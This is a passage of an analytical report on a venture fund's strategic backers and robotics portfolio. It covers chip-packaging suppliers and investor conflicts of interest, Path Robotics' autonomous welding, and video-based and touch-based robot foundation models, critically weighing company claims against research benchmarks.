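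A change in how its customers make their products might be a bigger danger for Resonac. SK Hynix, a leading maker of stacked memory, already fills the gaps with a liquid compound instead of a film. Memory makers are also working on hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper and leaves no gap to fill. A film supplier that learned of such a change only when orders fell would be left with a factory equipped for the wrong product. Learning of these changes early is probably a better reason to watch startups than the hope of selling them film, since most will buy very little for years.

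The same need for early information explains the laboratory that Resonac and its partners opened in Union City, California, on 20 April 2026. The laboratory belongs to US-JOINT, a consortium of 12 Japanese and American materials and equipment makers led by Resonac. The consortium grew out of two similar groups that Resonac runs in Japan. Asia Electronics Industry's *Resonac to Lead New R&D Consortium on Chip Packaging* listed ten members when Resonac first announced US-JOINT, and the printing company Toppan and the American manufacturer 3M joined later.

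ULVAC (2026), a consortium member that makes vacuum equipment, describes a working packaging line with clean rooms and machines for patterning, bonding, molding and plating. Chip designers can bring an idea and have the members' engineers build a trial version. Resonac (2026) says the aim is to cut the time needed to test a concept from about six months to as little as one. This target dates from the day the laboratory opened, and the consortium has not yet published results. Executives from AMD and Broadcom, both large chip designers, welcomed the project, but neither company is a member.

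Takahashi explained the thinking in a May interview with Jiji Press, *Resonac to Propel Advanced Chip R&D*. Chipmakers are running out of room to shrink circuits, so more of the improvement in AI chips has to come from packaging, which requires suppliers and customers to work closely together. In the Japanese version, he said he wanted to talk with customers from the concept stage and was glad to learn which designs and materials were coming.

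Resonac therefore uses the laboratory and the fund for similar purposes, but with different customers. The laboratory is for big technology companies, which know roughly what they will order. Matter's startups are further from production and may try something the big companies have not considered. Resonac would surely give up the fund before the laboratory.

### Nitto Denko, Sojitz and the rest

Nitto Denko is also interested in packaging. Hart reports that the company agreed with IBM in September 2025 to develop materials for chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer combines in one package instead of making a single large chip. The work deals with packages that bend, parts that expand at different rates, and electrical interference between closely spaced wires.

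The first two problems are related. Silicon expands by about 3 millionths of its length for each degree Celsius, and a typical plastic-based board by about 15 millionths. If both are 50 millimeters wide and warm by 100 degrees, the silicon grows by 0.015 millimeters and the board by 0.075. The difference of 0.06 millimeters is about the width of a hair, but it is enough to bend the package or crack a solder joint. The difference increases in proportion to the package's width, and AI packages keep getting bigger. A materials company can help by making layers that expand less or that stretch without cracking. Through Matter, Nitto Denko might see new ways of connecting chiplets early enough to design a material for them.

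Sojitz is a trading house, which earns money by arranging sales and supplies between other companies. Any startup that wants Japanese customers is potential business for it, even if Sojitz has no product in what the startup makes. Sojitz also knows what it is paying for, because its US subsidiary invested in Matter's first fund.

Every startup that designs a chip needs a company like TSMC to make it, and Quanta could build new networking chips into its servers. ASML has a less direct interest, since it sells to chip factories and few startups could afford its machines. It would benefit mainly if the startups' success led TSMC and others to build more factories. Kleiner Perkins is backing two former partners and is mostly an ordinary financial investor.

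### American software and Japanese production

Hsieh argues for bringing in Japanese companies because he sees the United States as strong in software and data, and Japan as strong in hardware. According to 聯合新聞網, he says Resonac and Nitto Denko could invest in startups alongside the fund and help those that cannot mass-produce their products. His example is Path Robotics, which works with the Japanese robot maker Yaskawa.

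He has held this view since at least 2024, when he told Nikkei that Japan's robot makers had to realize that customers wanted a complete solution of hardware, software and AI, not just a machine. He also praised Japanese customers' willingness to try robots. He hired Mark Kojo, the founder of the electronic parts distributor Chip One Stop, to represent the fund in Japan.

The claim about hardware is hard to dispute for chip materials. When Nvidia's chief executive visited Tokyo in July 2026, his dinner guests included the heads of Ajinomoto, the only supplier of a film used in leading-edge chip packages, and Nitto Boseki (no relation to Nitto Denko), which makes almost all of the world's supply of a thin glass cloth that keeps chips from warping. Mint's *Jensen Huang turns Tokyo izakaya into AI power summit* describes the visit as an effort to court suppliers. If the world's most valuable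 company has to court these suppliers, a startup with no sales history will find it much harder to get their attention, and an introduction from an investor they know could save it months.

Resonac, a materials supplier, can help a chip startup choose a film, test a package and perhaps get enough material during a shortage, but it can't assemble a robot. A robot startup needs motors, gearboxes and a contract manufacturer, and Quanta is the only named LP whose main business is assembling finished machines. The support that Hsieh describes should therefore help Matter's chip companies much more than its robot companies. Yaskawa would be more useful to the robot companies, but none of the reports lists it as an LP.

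Hsieh also told Nikkei that it is easier to go from hardware to software than the other way round. If that is right, the case for the partnership is slightly weaker, because Japanese manufacturers could eventually write the software themselves and would need American startups less.

### When a backer is also a supplier

Two companies might offer a suitable film to a startup that is designing a chip package. One of them is an LP in the fund that owns 20 percent of the startup. The LP's film costs more, but Matter's partner on the startup's board introduced the startup to the LP and will want the LP's money again for a third fund. The startup could feel some pressure to choose the LP's film even if nobody tells it to. The higher price would reduce the startup's profit, so every other LP would bear part of the extra cost.

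A second worry is that the startup's information could help a competitor. To get useful advice about materials, the startup has to explain what it is building, and the LP may be developing something similar or supplying a larger competitor. The LP could benefit without stealing anything if its engineers simply remember which approach failed.

These investments may also discourage startups and other suppliers from working together. A film maker that competes with Resonac may hold back its newest product if it suspects that Resonac will learn the details. A startup with TSMC-linked money, such as the networking company Eridu, might find it awkward to ask another chip manufacturer for a quote. TSMC, at least, has decades of practice at keeping its customers' designs secret from one another, and would lose far more than a venture investment if it stopped.

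Researchers have studied these problems mostly in corporate venture capital, where a company buys shares in startups itself. *Swimming with Sharks*, a 2008 paper by Riitta Katila, Jeff Rosenberger and Kathleen Eisenhardt, followed such investments in five US technology industries over 25 years. It found that founders took the risk of a corporate investor when they needed money or manufacturing help that established companies were best placed to provide, and when they could protect themselves by keeping secrets or taking the money later. Hardware startups fit the first condition well.

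In a related 2009 study of more than 1,600 startups that raised money in the 1990s, Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver found that a startup and a corporation in the same industry were less likely to make a deal where legal protection for inventions was weak, and more likely where it was strong. Under weak protection, the corporation could copy the invention that the founder had to reveal to get the money.

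There is evidence of benefits too. Thomas Chemmanur, Elena Loutskina and Xuan Tian found in a 2014 study that, among companies that had gone public, those with corporate venture investors produced more patents than similar companies with only independent venture investors. They partly credit the corporations' technical knowledge and patience with failure. Corporations may also be good at picking inventive startups, a possibility that statistical matching cannot fully rule out.

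An LP is one step further from the startup than the investors in these studies. It normally has no board seat or vote at the startup, so it can do less harm and probably less good. The GP takes on part of the conflict because it has to serve the startup as a director and the LP as a client.

Founders and fund managers have some fairly standard ways to limit the damage:

- The GP sends LPs financial reports, and shares technical details only if the startup agrees.
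- The startup remains free to buy from an LP's competitors and asks for more than one quote.
- A joint development contract settles beforehand who will own the results and for how long, if at all, the startup must deal only with that partner.
- The startup files patents before it shows an LP how the product works.
- No LP gets a right of first refusal, which would let it match any offer to buy the startup. Other buyers might not bother to bid if they expected to lose the company after months of work.

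Matter has not published the terms it gives strategic LPs, so founders have to ask which of these apply. Its mix of backers helps somewhat, because ASML, TSMC, Resonac and Quanta work at different stages of production and seldom compete. Phoenix Venture Partners chose its corporate LPs on the same principle. Resonac and Nitto Denko overlap more, since both want to supply materials for advanced packages, but a startup in that field could at least use one company's interest to negotiate better terms with the other.

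## Path Robotics: welding robots in factories

Hsieh gave Path Robotics as his example of American software working with Japanese hardware. The company is in Columbus, Ohio, and its robots weld metal parts without anyone programming them first. Path is the furthest along of the robot companies Matter has backed in selling physical AI in the strict sense, and manufacturers already pay for its robots' work.

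### Why welding resists ordinary robots

Robots have welded car bodies for decades, because carmakers clamp every piece in exactly the same place. Most other welding is still manual. Robert Cormican, whose startup Forge Robotics competes with Path, says in The Irish Times' *Meet the 23-year-old building self-programming robots for US factories* (2026) that a complex part can require programming up to 2,000 points by hand, which takes about 160 hours. That adds only about a minute per part in a run of 10,000, but 16 hours per part in a run of ten, where a human welder would usually be cheaper.

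Even a good program fails if the seam, the line where two pieces meet, is not where the programmer expected. *Autonomous Welding Robots* (2022), a patent application from Path, says the tip of the welding tool should be within 1 millimeter of its target. Companies that make small batches often work from simplified drawings, and the real seam can be a centimeter or more from the drawn one. The gap between the pieces also varies. If one plate is slightly short, the usual amount of metal won't fill the joint.

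Heat from welding then moves the parts again. A one-meter piece of steel that warms by 100 degrees Celsius gets about 1.2 millimeters longer, which is already more than the tolerance. As the weld cools, it shrinks and pulls the plates out of line, but a pre-programmed robot keeps following its original path.

### From scan to finished weld

Path's system first scans the part. Path Robotics says the current version has two cameras and four lasers around the torch. Software combines their measurements into a point cloud, a 3D map made of points, with detail finer than a millimeter. A neural network filters out false reflections from shiny metal.

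Next, the software finds the seam by working out which pixels or points belong to it and which belong to the clamps. If the customer has a design file, the software can start from the seam's expected position and correct it. An operator can also choose among several possible seams.

The third step is planning. The software divides the seam into waypoints and considers several torch angles at each. *Autonomous welding robots* (Lonsberry, Lonsberry and colleagues, 2026), a patent that covers this step, describes comparing 3D models of the arm and the clamps and discarding any angle at which they would collide. A graph search, the kind of method navigation apps use to choose among roads, can then link the remaining angles into one path. With 50 waypoints and 20 angles at each, the software has only 1,000 positions to check for collisions, but there are far too many possible routes to try them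 all.

During welding, the system changes the settings and the amount of metal as the gap widens or narrows. Thick joints need several layers of weld. Path Robotics' *Intelligent Welding Cells* says the software uses the scan to determine how many layers to lay down and where each should go.

Finally, the system inspects the weld and keeps the data for training. Cameras and lasers can measure a weld's shape and find surface faults, but finding trapped gas or an unjoined patch inside usually takes ultrasound or X-rays. A weld that passed only a camera or laser inspection could therefore still have internal faults.

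Path has some legal protection for this method. After a challenge filed in June 2025, the US patent office confirmed all 20 claims of the patent in August 2026 and accepted nine new ones. But others have used the same general idea. *A sensor enabled robotic strategy* (Loukas, 2022) reported an average error of 0.12 millimeters when a robot used a sensor to locate loosely placed joints. The equipment maker ESAB now sells a welding robot that uses cameras and lasers to avoid manual programming, according to Climate Control News' *Robotic welding gets intelligent* (2026). Any advantage Path has is more likely to come from its data.

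### Obsidian and its training data

Path uses two AI models. The Weld World Model is a neural network that learned to simulate welding from recordings of real welds. Obsidian controls the robot. Path trained Obsidian in the simulator by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to good results. A ruined weld costs nothing in a simulator, so Obsidian can practice far more than a real robot could. But it may learn something that works only in simulation, so Path feeds data from real welds back into the simulator to reduce this risk. Path calls the simulator the world's most accurate but gives no error rate for it.

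Obsidian came out in September 2025, according to Shortt's *In America, the Dawn of Physical AI for Manufacturing*. Path markets it as a foundational model for welding. It is much narrower than the usual robot foundation model, which is meant to handle many tasks.

Path says that over eight years its customers' robots and its own data farm have produced tens of millions of inches of weld for training. If a busy robot welds for 1,000 hours a year at 15 inches a minute, it produces 900,000 inches a year. Thirty million inches would be about 33 years of work for one robot, or three years for 11 robots. By this rough estimate, the fleet that produced the data was small or lightly used, unless Path recorded only a small part of its welding.

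### Matter's investment

Brothers Andy and Alex Lonsberry noticed the demand for welding robots while earning their doctorates at Case Western Reserve University, according to Robotics 24/7's *Path Robotics Raises $100M in Series C Financing for Autonomous Welding*. They founded Path in 2018. According to Smart Business Dealmakers, the company raised $56 million in May 2021 at a valuation of $235 million, and another $100 million two months later in a round led by Tiger Global.

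Matter and Drive Capital led the $100 million Series D in October 2024, and the other investors included Yamaha's venture arm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, according to The Robot Report. Andy Lonsberry, the chief executive, said Path wanted an investor who understood that it builds software but that the software runs hardware. The amount Matter invested in the round is not public.

On 10 November 2026 Path announced a $300 million Series E at a valuation of $2.45 billion, nearly four times the previous one. *Path Robotics nearly quadruples its valuation to $2.45bn* (Dina, 2026) does not list Matter among the investors in the new round, but Matter's existing shares should still have gained a lot. If the earlier valuation was $640 million and the new one includes the $300 million raised, the older shares are now worth $2.15 billion, or about 3.4 times as much. A $20 million stake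 bought at the old price would be worth $67 million on paper.

The actual multiple could be different, because Matter may have paid less than the previous valuation implies. Path had raised $170 million before the Series D, which brought the known total to $570 million, but Dina puts the total at more than $610 million. Some of the difference of more than $40 million may have been raised between the two rounds at a higher price. The gain almost certainly belongs to Matter's first fund.

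### Yaskawa's arms and a walking welder

Path buys its robot arms instead of making them. Path Robotics' *AF-1 Welding Robot* describes a cell (an enclosed workstation) for small parts. Yaskawa arms do the welding, and Universal Robots arms pick up the pieces and fit them together. *Partners / Path Robotics*, from Yaskawa's American robot division, Yaskawa Motoman, lists Path as a partner that supplies complete welding systems.

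The partnership supports Hsieh's argument, but it is not exclusive. In June 2026 Yaskawa also agreed to put welding software from Path's Canadian rival Novarc on its robots (Novarc, 2026). Yaskawa can sell arms whichever software company succeeds, but Matter needs Path to succeed. Path isn't tied to Yaskawa either, since its patent application also lists arms from ABB and KUKA as suitable.

On 16 April 2026, Path launched Rove, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that carries Path's welding system to parts too big to bring to a cell, such as ship hulls. In its launch announcement, Path acknowledges that people have long considered legged robots too unstable for precise welding. If the body tilts by a tenth of a degree with the torch a meter away, the tip moves 1.7 millimeters, enough to miss the seam. Path says Obsidian's perception and adaptability solve this, but it gave no accuracy figure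 at the launch.

Saronic, which builds autonomous boats, agreed to evaluate Rove at its shipyard in Louisiana. Path had 50 preorders by November and expects the robots to start working beside human welders in 2027. Rove is still an early product, so most of the evidence about Path comes from its welding cells.

### Customers, prices and results

Customers can pay by the inch of weld, with nothing up front, according to Path Robotics' *Comprehensive AI Information*. The rate, which is not public, covers equipment, maintenance and support. Andrew Lien, Path's head of product, writes in Machine Design's *The Next Leap in Welding Automation* that installation often takes 100 days or less. He adds that Path will test a customer's parts in simulation and then weld real ones before anyone signs a contract. Charging by the inch puts most of the risk on Path, which earns nothing when a robot is idle.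 Path also has to pay for the equipment, so growth takes a lot of investors' money.

Almost all the available performance figures come from Path itself. The barge builder LAD Services expects Path's robots to halve its production time, according to Path Robotics (2026). Lien reports significantly higher output at TYCROP, a Canadian maker of energy and transport equipment, but gives no number.

| Claim | Who made it | Caution |
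|---|---|---|
| At least 97% of welds pass inspection the first time | Path | No inspection method given |
| Nearly 99% pass, against 60–70% for human welders | Path's head of product | The compared jobs are not described |
| Four times the productivity of manual welding | Path | No test conditions given |
| 17 times faster | Path | Compared with robot programming on one page and manual welding on another |
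| At least 30% lower cost | Path | No customer's accounts to check it against |
| Half the production time for barges | LAD Services, a customer | An expectation, not a result |

If a part has 20 welds and faults occur independently, increasing the success rate per weld from 97 to 99 percent increases the share of fault-free parts from 54 to 82 percent. The 65 percent figure for human welders is hard to believe as a per-weld rate, because people would almost never complete a 20-weld part without a fault. Lien may be counting whole parts instead of single welds, or comparing only very difficult jobs.

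Path's cells also vary in how much irregularity they can handle. The AF-1 takes finished parts of up to 50 pounds with no more than eight components, and the components' dimensions must be within 0.78 millimeters of the design. Path recommends it for medium to high volumes of similar parts, which is fairly close to ordinary automation. Path says the larger AW-3 can weld parts up to 60 feet long with varying gaps, which makes it a better example of what AI adds.

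The best evidence of demand is Path's large customers, which include Lockheed Martin and HII, the biggest American military shipbuilder. Path says its annual recurring revenue grew 17-fold in 18 months but did not give the starting figure. Growth from $1 million to $17 million would make the new valuation 144 times revenue, while growth from $5 million to $85 million would make it 29 times.

The agreement with HII could be worth up to $600 million over seven years, according to PortNews' *HII signs seven-year robotics deals worth up to $900m*. That averages at most about $86 million a year, and it is not a firm order. Path must first develop an automated production line with HII and Gupta's company, GrayMatter, and prove that the work meets Navy standards. MarineLink's *Path Robotics, GrayMatter Robotics Sign Production Agreements With HII* reports that HII will then start buying small steel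 structures from the line if cost, schedule and quality are good enough. Path would earn part of its revenue as a shipbuilding subcontractor, which is probably less profitable than software.

### How short of welders is the United States?

Path says more than 400,000 American welding jobs are unfilled, but that number started as a forecast. An older Path brochure, *Truly Autonomous Welding*, attributes it to the American Welding Society, which predicted a deficit of that size by 2024.

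Official figures make a welder shortage on the scale Path describes very unlikely. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts somewhat more than 400,000 people working as welders, cutters, solderers and brazers nationwide, so about half of all such jobs would have to be empty. In 2025 the Bureau put unfilled manufacturing jobs of every kind at around 400,000. It expects roughly 45,000 openings a year for welders and related workers, mostly to replace people who retire or change occupation. Their median pay was about $51,000 in 2024, only slightly above the median for all jobs, and such a large shortage should have pushed it much higher.

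When it launched Obsidian, Path Robotics instead said the country would need 320,500 new welders by 2029, or about 80,000 a year. This figure is more plausible, but it measures how many people employers will need to hire, and many of those jobs will go to newly trained welders.

Some employers do have trouble hiring. Joseph Crappell, LAD's general manager, said the company could not make everything it needed to with people alone. Shipyards need skilled welders in particular places, and a national average can hide a local shortage. But Path's business doesn't depend on a national shortage. Path says people still do 80 percent of welding by hand, and a factory with plenty of welders might still buy a robot that cut its costs by 30 percent.

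### From welding to other tasks

Path gives Huang's argument some support. Its customers can supply a design file and get a welded part without programming a robot, which is close to the "missing fab" he describes, at least for welding. If the HII agreement reaches its second stage, Path will take orders for finished structures, much as a chip fab takes orders for chips.

But welding avoids many of the difficulties of other manual work. The metal is stiff, clamps hold it still, and the torch never has to grip anything. The seam gives the robot a clear target, and the finished weld can be measured. Folding a shirt or threading a cable through a machine has none of these advantages, and general AI models still fail most often at grasping. A robot would learn very little about either job from millions of inches of weld data.

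Path's own expansion will be a better test. Lonsberry says the goal is to automate "the entire factory", and in 2025 the company was already testing robots that find parts in a bin and assemble them. If Path can add assembly within a year or two using the same sensors and a modest amount of new data, welding will have been a good start toward robots for many tasks. If assembly needs another eight years of data, Path could still be an excellent investment, but robots would spread one trade at a time. Rhoda AI and Tacta Systems, which Matter has also backed, are trying to avoid that slow route by building robots that can learn new tasks from the start.

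## Rhoda AI, Tacta Systems and Anvil Robotics: robots that learn new tasks

Path's data covers only welding. A company that wants one robot to do many jobs needs data on all of them, which nobody has yet. Three startups in Matter's portfolio deal with this shortage in different ways. Rhoda AI trains its model mostly on ordinary video, Tacta Systems is giving robots a sense of touch, and Anvil Robotics sells ready-made equipment to teams that want to train robots themselves.

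### The shortage of robot data

Language models learned from text that was already on the internet, but there is no similar store of robot actions. A recording is useful for training only if it pairs the robot's camera footage with the motor commands that followed. Developers usually get such recordings by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time and ties up a robot.

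Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SWAM*, assembled one of the larger collections that researchers have described. It has about 47,000 hours of material, but only a fifth of it comes from robots:

| Material | Hours | Records actions? |
|---|---|---|
| General video clips | 10,910 | No |
| Video filmed from a person's own viewpoint | 10,986 | No |
| People working with handheld grippers | 15,285 | Yes |
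| Robot demonstrations | 9,836 | Yes |

As a compromise, a person does the task with a handheld gripper like a robot's. The gripper records its own movements, so collecting the data doesn't require a robot.

The robot demonstrations in the table would last less than 14 months if played back without a break. Rhoda's base model learned from hundreds of years of video, according to *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, RoboPapers' page for a podcast episode with the company's researchers. Even 200 years of video would be nearly 180 times as much as the robot data.

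The usual robot foundation model is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Developers start with a model that has learned from pictures and text on the web, then train it on robot demonstrations until it can turn a camera image and an instruction into motor commands. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, a 2026 Nvidia paper by Ye, Ge and colleagues, gives an example of what VLAs can and can't do. A VLA can move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift because it can recognize Swift from web data and has seen robots move cans, but it can't untie a shoelace unless its robot data included that motion. Du, a Harvard computer scientist who works on video-based robots, says in the Kempner Institute's *A New Kind of AI Model Gives Robots a Visual Imagination* that language "contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves."

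### How Rhoda turns video into movement

On 10 March 2026, after 18 months of secrecy, Rhoda AI unveiled FutureVision, a robot foundation model for factories and warehouses. Rhoda says it first trained the model on hundreds of millions of internet videos, which fits the podcast's figure if a typical clip lasts about half a minute.

In this kind of training, the model is given the start of a clip and predicts the next frames. The clips don't need labels, because the predictions can be compared with the rest of the clip. To predict well, the model has to learn how things move, such as that a cup falls when nobody is holding it, or that a pulled sleeve drags the rest of the shirt along. Rhoda then trains the model on a much smaller amount of robot data, which connects the predicted video to the movements of a particular robot.

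Suppose the robot has to lift a metal part out of a bin. FutureVision works in a loop:

1. The cameras record the bin, the part and the robot's arm.
2. The model generates a short video of what the cameras should see next, such as the gripper closing on the part.
3. The model converts this video into the arm movements that would produce it.
4. The robot starts to move, the cameras take new pictures, and the model makes a new prediction from them.

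If the part rolls away, the next prediction starts from its new position. Rhoda says the loop repeats every few hundred milliseconds, or perhaps three to five times a second. CNA's *Rhoda AI raises $450 million at $1.7 billion valuation* says dozens of times a second. The motors may receive commands at the higher rate while the predictions come more slowly.

Nvidia's DreamZero, the model that Ye and colleagues built, works on a similar principle. They split the problem into two probabilities, where the bar means "given":

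P(video and actions | past images, instruction) = P(video | past images, instruction) × P(actions | past images, predicted video)

A model can learn the first part, what should happen next, from any video, with or without a robot in it. The second part, which movements would make that happen, requires robot data, but it is an easier problem because the pictures before and after a movement narrow down what the movement was. A VLA has no separate prediction of what should happen, so it has to learn how objects behave mostly from the scarce robot data.

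DreamZero learns both parts together in one network. *mimic-video* (2025) describes a stricter separation, in which the video model stays fixed and robot data is used only to train a separate decoder that produces the motor commands.

Rhoda says a new task often takes as little as ten hours of teleoperation data, though the podcast page lists 20 hours. Both figures are plausible. Nvidia's team used 12 hours of data to adapt DreamZero to packing fruit, 33 for folding shirts and 40 for clearing tables. Ten hours is little more than a day's work for one operator, so a factory could retrain the robot whenever it introduced a new product.

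The approach needs a lot of computing power because generating video is slow. In its simplest form, DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut the planning time to 0.15 seconds with faster software, a modified model and two of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Ye and colleagues say some VLAs run about three times as often on consumer graphics cards. Rhoda's customers may have to pay more for computing than a VLA's customers would, although chips, unlike an operator's time, get cheaper.

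### The factory trial and the funding round

Rhoda's main evidence from outside the laboratory is a trial in high-volume manufacturing. The company says its system completed a component-processing job in under two minutes per cycle, without human intervention, and beat the customer's targets. Investing News Network's *AI Robotics Startup Rhoda Hits US$1.7 Billion Valuation After Successful Funding Round* describes what is probably the same trial, a test in a car plant with off-the-shelf robots.

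When Rhoda announced the result, it did not say how many cycles the robot ran, how many failed, what the targets were or how long a person takes to do the same job. The number of cycles is the most important omission. If the robot completed 20 cycles without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. It would need to complete about 300 without a failure to rule out a rate above 1 percent. At two minutes each, 300 cycles would take ten hours, so Rhoda could run such a test in a day or two.

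"Without human intervention" also doesn't rule out failures, since a robot can drop a part and move on to the next one without help. In the announcement, Jens Wiese, a former Volkswagen executive, says he was impressed by how well the system adapts, but his praise isn't independent because his firm, Leitmotif, is one of Rhoda's investors.

Rhoda announced the trial with its $450 million Series A, which valued the company at $1.7 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Rhoda AI raises $450M to build foundational robotics models* (2026) reports that Premji Invest, an Indian investment firm, led the round. Rhoda named nine firms as backers, including Matter. The round is separate from Matter's own $450 million fund, and the size of Matter's investment is not public. If the valuation includes the new money, a $10 million investment would have bought about 0.6 percent of the company.

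Rhoda plans to license FutureVision to companies that use other robots, and it is also developing its own hardware, including humanoids. Licensing would let it grow without building factories, but only if the model can be adapted to new robots with little extra training. Nvidia's DreamZero provides some evidence that this is possible. Nvidia trained it on one two-armed robot and adapted it to another with about 30 minutes of data, after which it could pick up objects that were not in that data, such as pumpkins and teddy bears. However, the two robots had similar grippers, so the switch was fairly easy.

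### Tests with new objects and new places

Researchers call models like DreamZero world-action models because they predict both what will happen in the world and what the robot should do. In 2026, several groups tested whether such models could handle objects and places missing from the training data, which is the ability Rhoda is selling.

Nvidia's test was one of the broadest. The team collected about 500 hours of teleoperation data in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices, then tested DreamZero in a new place with new objects. On ten kinds of task that the training data covered, such as stacking cups and folding shorts, DreamZero made 62.2 percent of the possible progress over 80 attempts, while the best VLA made 27.4 percent. On ten kinds of task that were missing from the data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero made 39.5 percent and the best VLA 16.3 percent.

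Other groups varied the design. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026), from the research team at the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, describes a model that learned only from recordings of people and robots handling things, without general internet video. *PointWAM* (2026) describes a model that predicts how a scene will change in three dimensions. Zhou and colleagues compared their model with the one Wang, Huang and colleagues had released two months earlier in *OpenWAM* (2026). *Faster-WAM* (2026) includes a simulated test in which the backgrounds, camera positions and lighting changed.

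| Source | Test | Video-based model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Real robot, familiar tasks in new places | 62.2% progress | 27.4%, best VLA |
| Ye and colleagues | Real robot, new tasks | 39.5% progress | 16.3%, VLA |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | Real robot, 100 tasks in new scenes | 44.1% success | 17.1%, same design with 1% of the final-stage data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Real robot, three tasks with new objects and backgrounds | 40% success | 23.3%, another video-based model |
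| *PointWAM* | Real robot, a box missing from training | 58.3% success | 16.7% and 25%, two rivals |
| *Faster-WAM* | Simulation, changed conditions | 69.5% success (LingBot-VA) | 85.7%, the VLA π0.5 |

The approach carries over to new objects and places, but far less reliably than a factory would need. Progress scores are also higher than completion rates because they count partial work. In Nvidia's tests of new tasks with a single-armed robot, DreamZero made 49 percent of the possible progress but completed only 22.5 percent of its attempts. The two VLAs completed 12.5 and 7.5 percent.

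Some of the samples may be very small. The *PointWAM* percentages are consistent with 7 successes in 12 attempts, compared with 2 and 3 for the rival models. Most of these researchers were also testing their own models on tasks they chose.

In the simulated test, LingBot-VA, a video-based model, succeeded only 53.1 percent of the time when the background changed, while π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, succeeded 94.6 percent of the time. Learning from video therefore doesn't guarantee that a robot will cope with a new room. The variety of the robot data may matter as much as the type of model. Nvidia's team found some support for this when it trained DreamZero on two datasets of 500 hours each. DreamZero made 50 percent progress on simple tasks after training on the varied dataset and 33 percent after training on the repetitive one.

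AgiBot's results show how much robot data still matters. Success rose from 17.1 to 44.1 percent as the data used in the final stage of training grew from 300 to 30,000 hours, and skills with more data generally did better. The fitted trend implies that a skill with a 20 percent success rate would reach about 63 percent with ten times as much data. This may be too optimistic, because the hardest skills could also be the hardest to record. Closing zippers, for example, had only 16.4 hours of data, and the robots failed in all 240 attempts. Internet video might reduce the need for robot data, but AgiBot's model did not use it, so these results don't show how much robot data Rhoda will save.

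A smaller Nvidia experiment tested Rhoda's premise more directly. The team gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine tasks it had not trained on, with no record of their movements. Its average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 percent. The margins of error are wide enough that the improvement could be chance. If the improvement holds up, it would be very good news for Rhoda, because people have already filmed themselves doing almost every kind of manual work.

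DreamZero's advantage mostly disappeared once the models had trained for a specific job. It was still clearly better than the VLAs at packing fruit, but only about equal at folding shirts and clearing tables. Factories will usually train a robot for its job before putting it to work, so for many of Rhoda's customers, video may reduce the data needed for each new job rather than make the robot better at it.

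VLAs are also reaching customers. *Robot.com Launches R-noid* (2026), a press release from June, describes a commercial robot that uses Physical Intelligence's π0.7 for packing, picking and folding. Rhoda's complaint that VLAs struggle outside the laboratory may soon be out of date. VLAs and video-based models are starting to merge. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, describes a video-based model called UniWAM that includes a reasoning module like those in VLAs.

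### Tacta and the sense of touch

Many of the remaining failures happen when the robot touches something. In one of AgiBot's smaller tests, the robot had to pick up a specified object from a group of four (a sponge, an apple, a computer mouse and a remote control). It touched the right object and no other in 95 percent of attempts, but picked it up in only 37.5 percent. This version of the model had less training than the one in the table, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between them. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) reports a similar problem with robot hands. In 720 trials per model, with objects such as a water bottle and a tennis ball, the main difficulty was getting and keeping a grip.

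Tacta Systems, also in Palo Alto, wants to solve this with touch. The Robot Report's *Tacta Systems raises $75M to give robots a ‘smart nervous system’* (2025) describes the company's product as combining tactile skill and spatial awareness for delicate work that varies from one item to the next.

A camera can't measure force, and the robot's fingers often block its view of where they touch the object. Suppose a robot holds a half-kilogram bottle, which weighs about 4.9 newtons, between two fingers. Friction has to hold the bottle up, so each finger must press with a force of at least the weight divided by twice the coefficient of friction, a number that describes how well the surfaces grip each other. If the coefficient is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the bottle is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.2, the minimum rises to 12.3 newtons. The wet and dry bottles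 may look identical on camera, but a sensor in the fingertip can detect the first tiny slip, and the robot can tighten its grip before the bottle falls. The sensor can also keep the robot from crushing a paper cup.

Touch may not be the only solution or the cheapest one. AgiBot's team raised the pickup rate in its four-object test from 22.5 to 37.5 percent just by changing how it trained the model. In another test, one of its robots often dropped large cups while shaking them, but a second robot with a wider gripper held them securely. Tacta's sensors have to offer more than better training and better-shaped grippers can.

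Tacta also has a harder data problem than Rhoda. Internet videos show people gripping things but don't record how hard they press, so Tacta or its customers will have to collect that information with sensors. The two approaches could eventually be combined. Ye and colleagues suggest that future models could predict touch and force as well as video. A robot could then predict roughly what a good grip should feel like before it closed its fingers.

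Tacta Systems (2025) announced $75 million in funding on 26 June 2025, made up of a previously undisclosed $11 million seed round led by Matter and a $64 million Series A led by America's Frontier Fund and SBVA. Matter therefore invested much earlier in Tacta than in Rhoda, and probably owns a larger share of Tacta than of Rhoda. Tacta does not seem to have published success rates for its robots, so the evidence for its approach comes mainly from other companies' failures.

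### Anvil's kits for robot developers

A team needs a working robot before it can collect any data. It has to choose arms and cameras, connect them to a computer and get all the software to work together. Mike Xia, Anvil's chief executive, says in Sacra's *Anvil Addresses Robotics Setup Bottleneck* that some teams had four or five engineers working for five to six months on their first system. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that work costs between $330,000 and $500,000.

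Anvil sells kits that do this work in advance. The kits let developers start training two types of robot arm, OpenArm and YAM, on the first day, according to raising.fi's *Anvil Robotics Raises $5.5 Million in Seed Funding*. They are modular, so a team can combine different parts. Researchers already use both types of arm. *PointWAM* reports tests on OpenArm, and YAM was the second robot in Nvidia's DreamZero experiments.

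Sacra's *Anvil* reports that Matter invested $1 million in Anvil in 2025, shortly after Xia and Vijay Pradeep founded the company, and co-led a $5.5 million seed round with Humba Ventures in April 2026. Anvil Robotics' *Anvil raises $6.5m USD* puts the seed round at $6.5 million, apparently because the company includes the $1 million from 2025.

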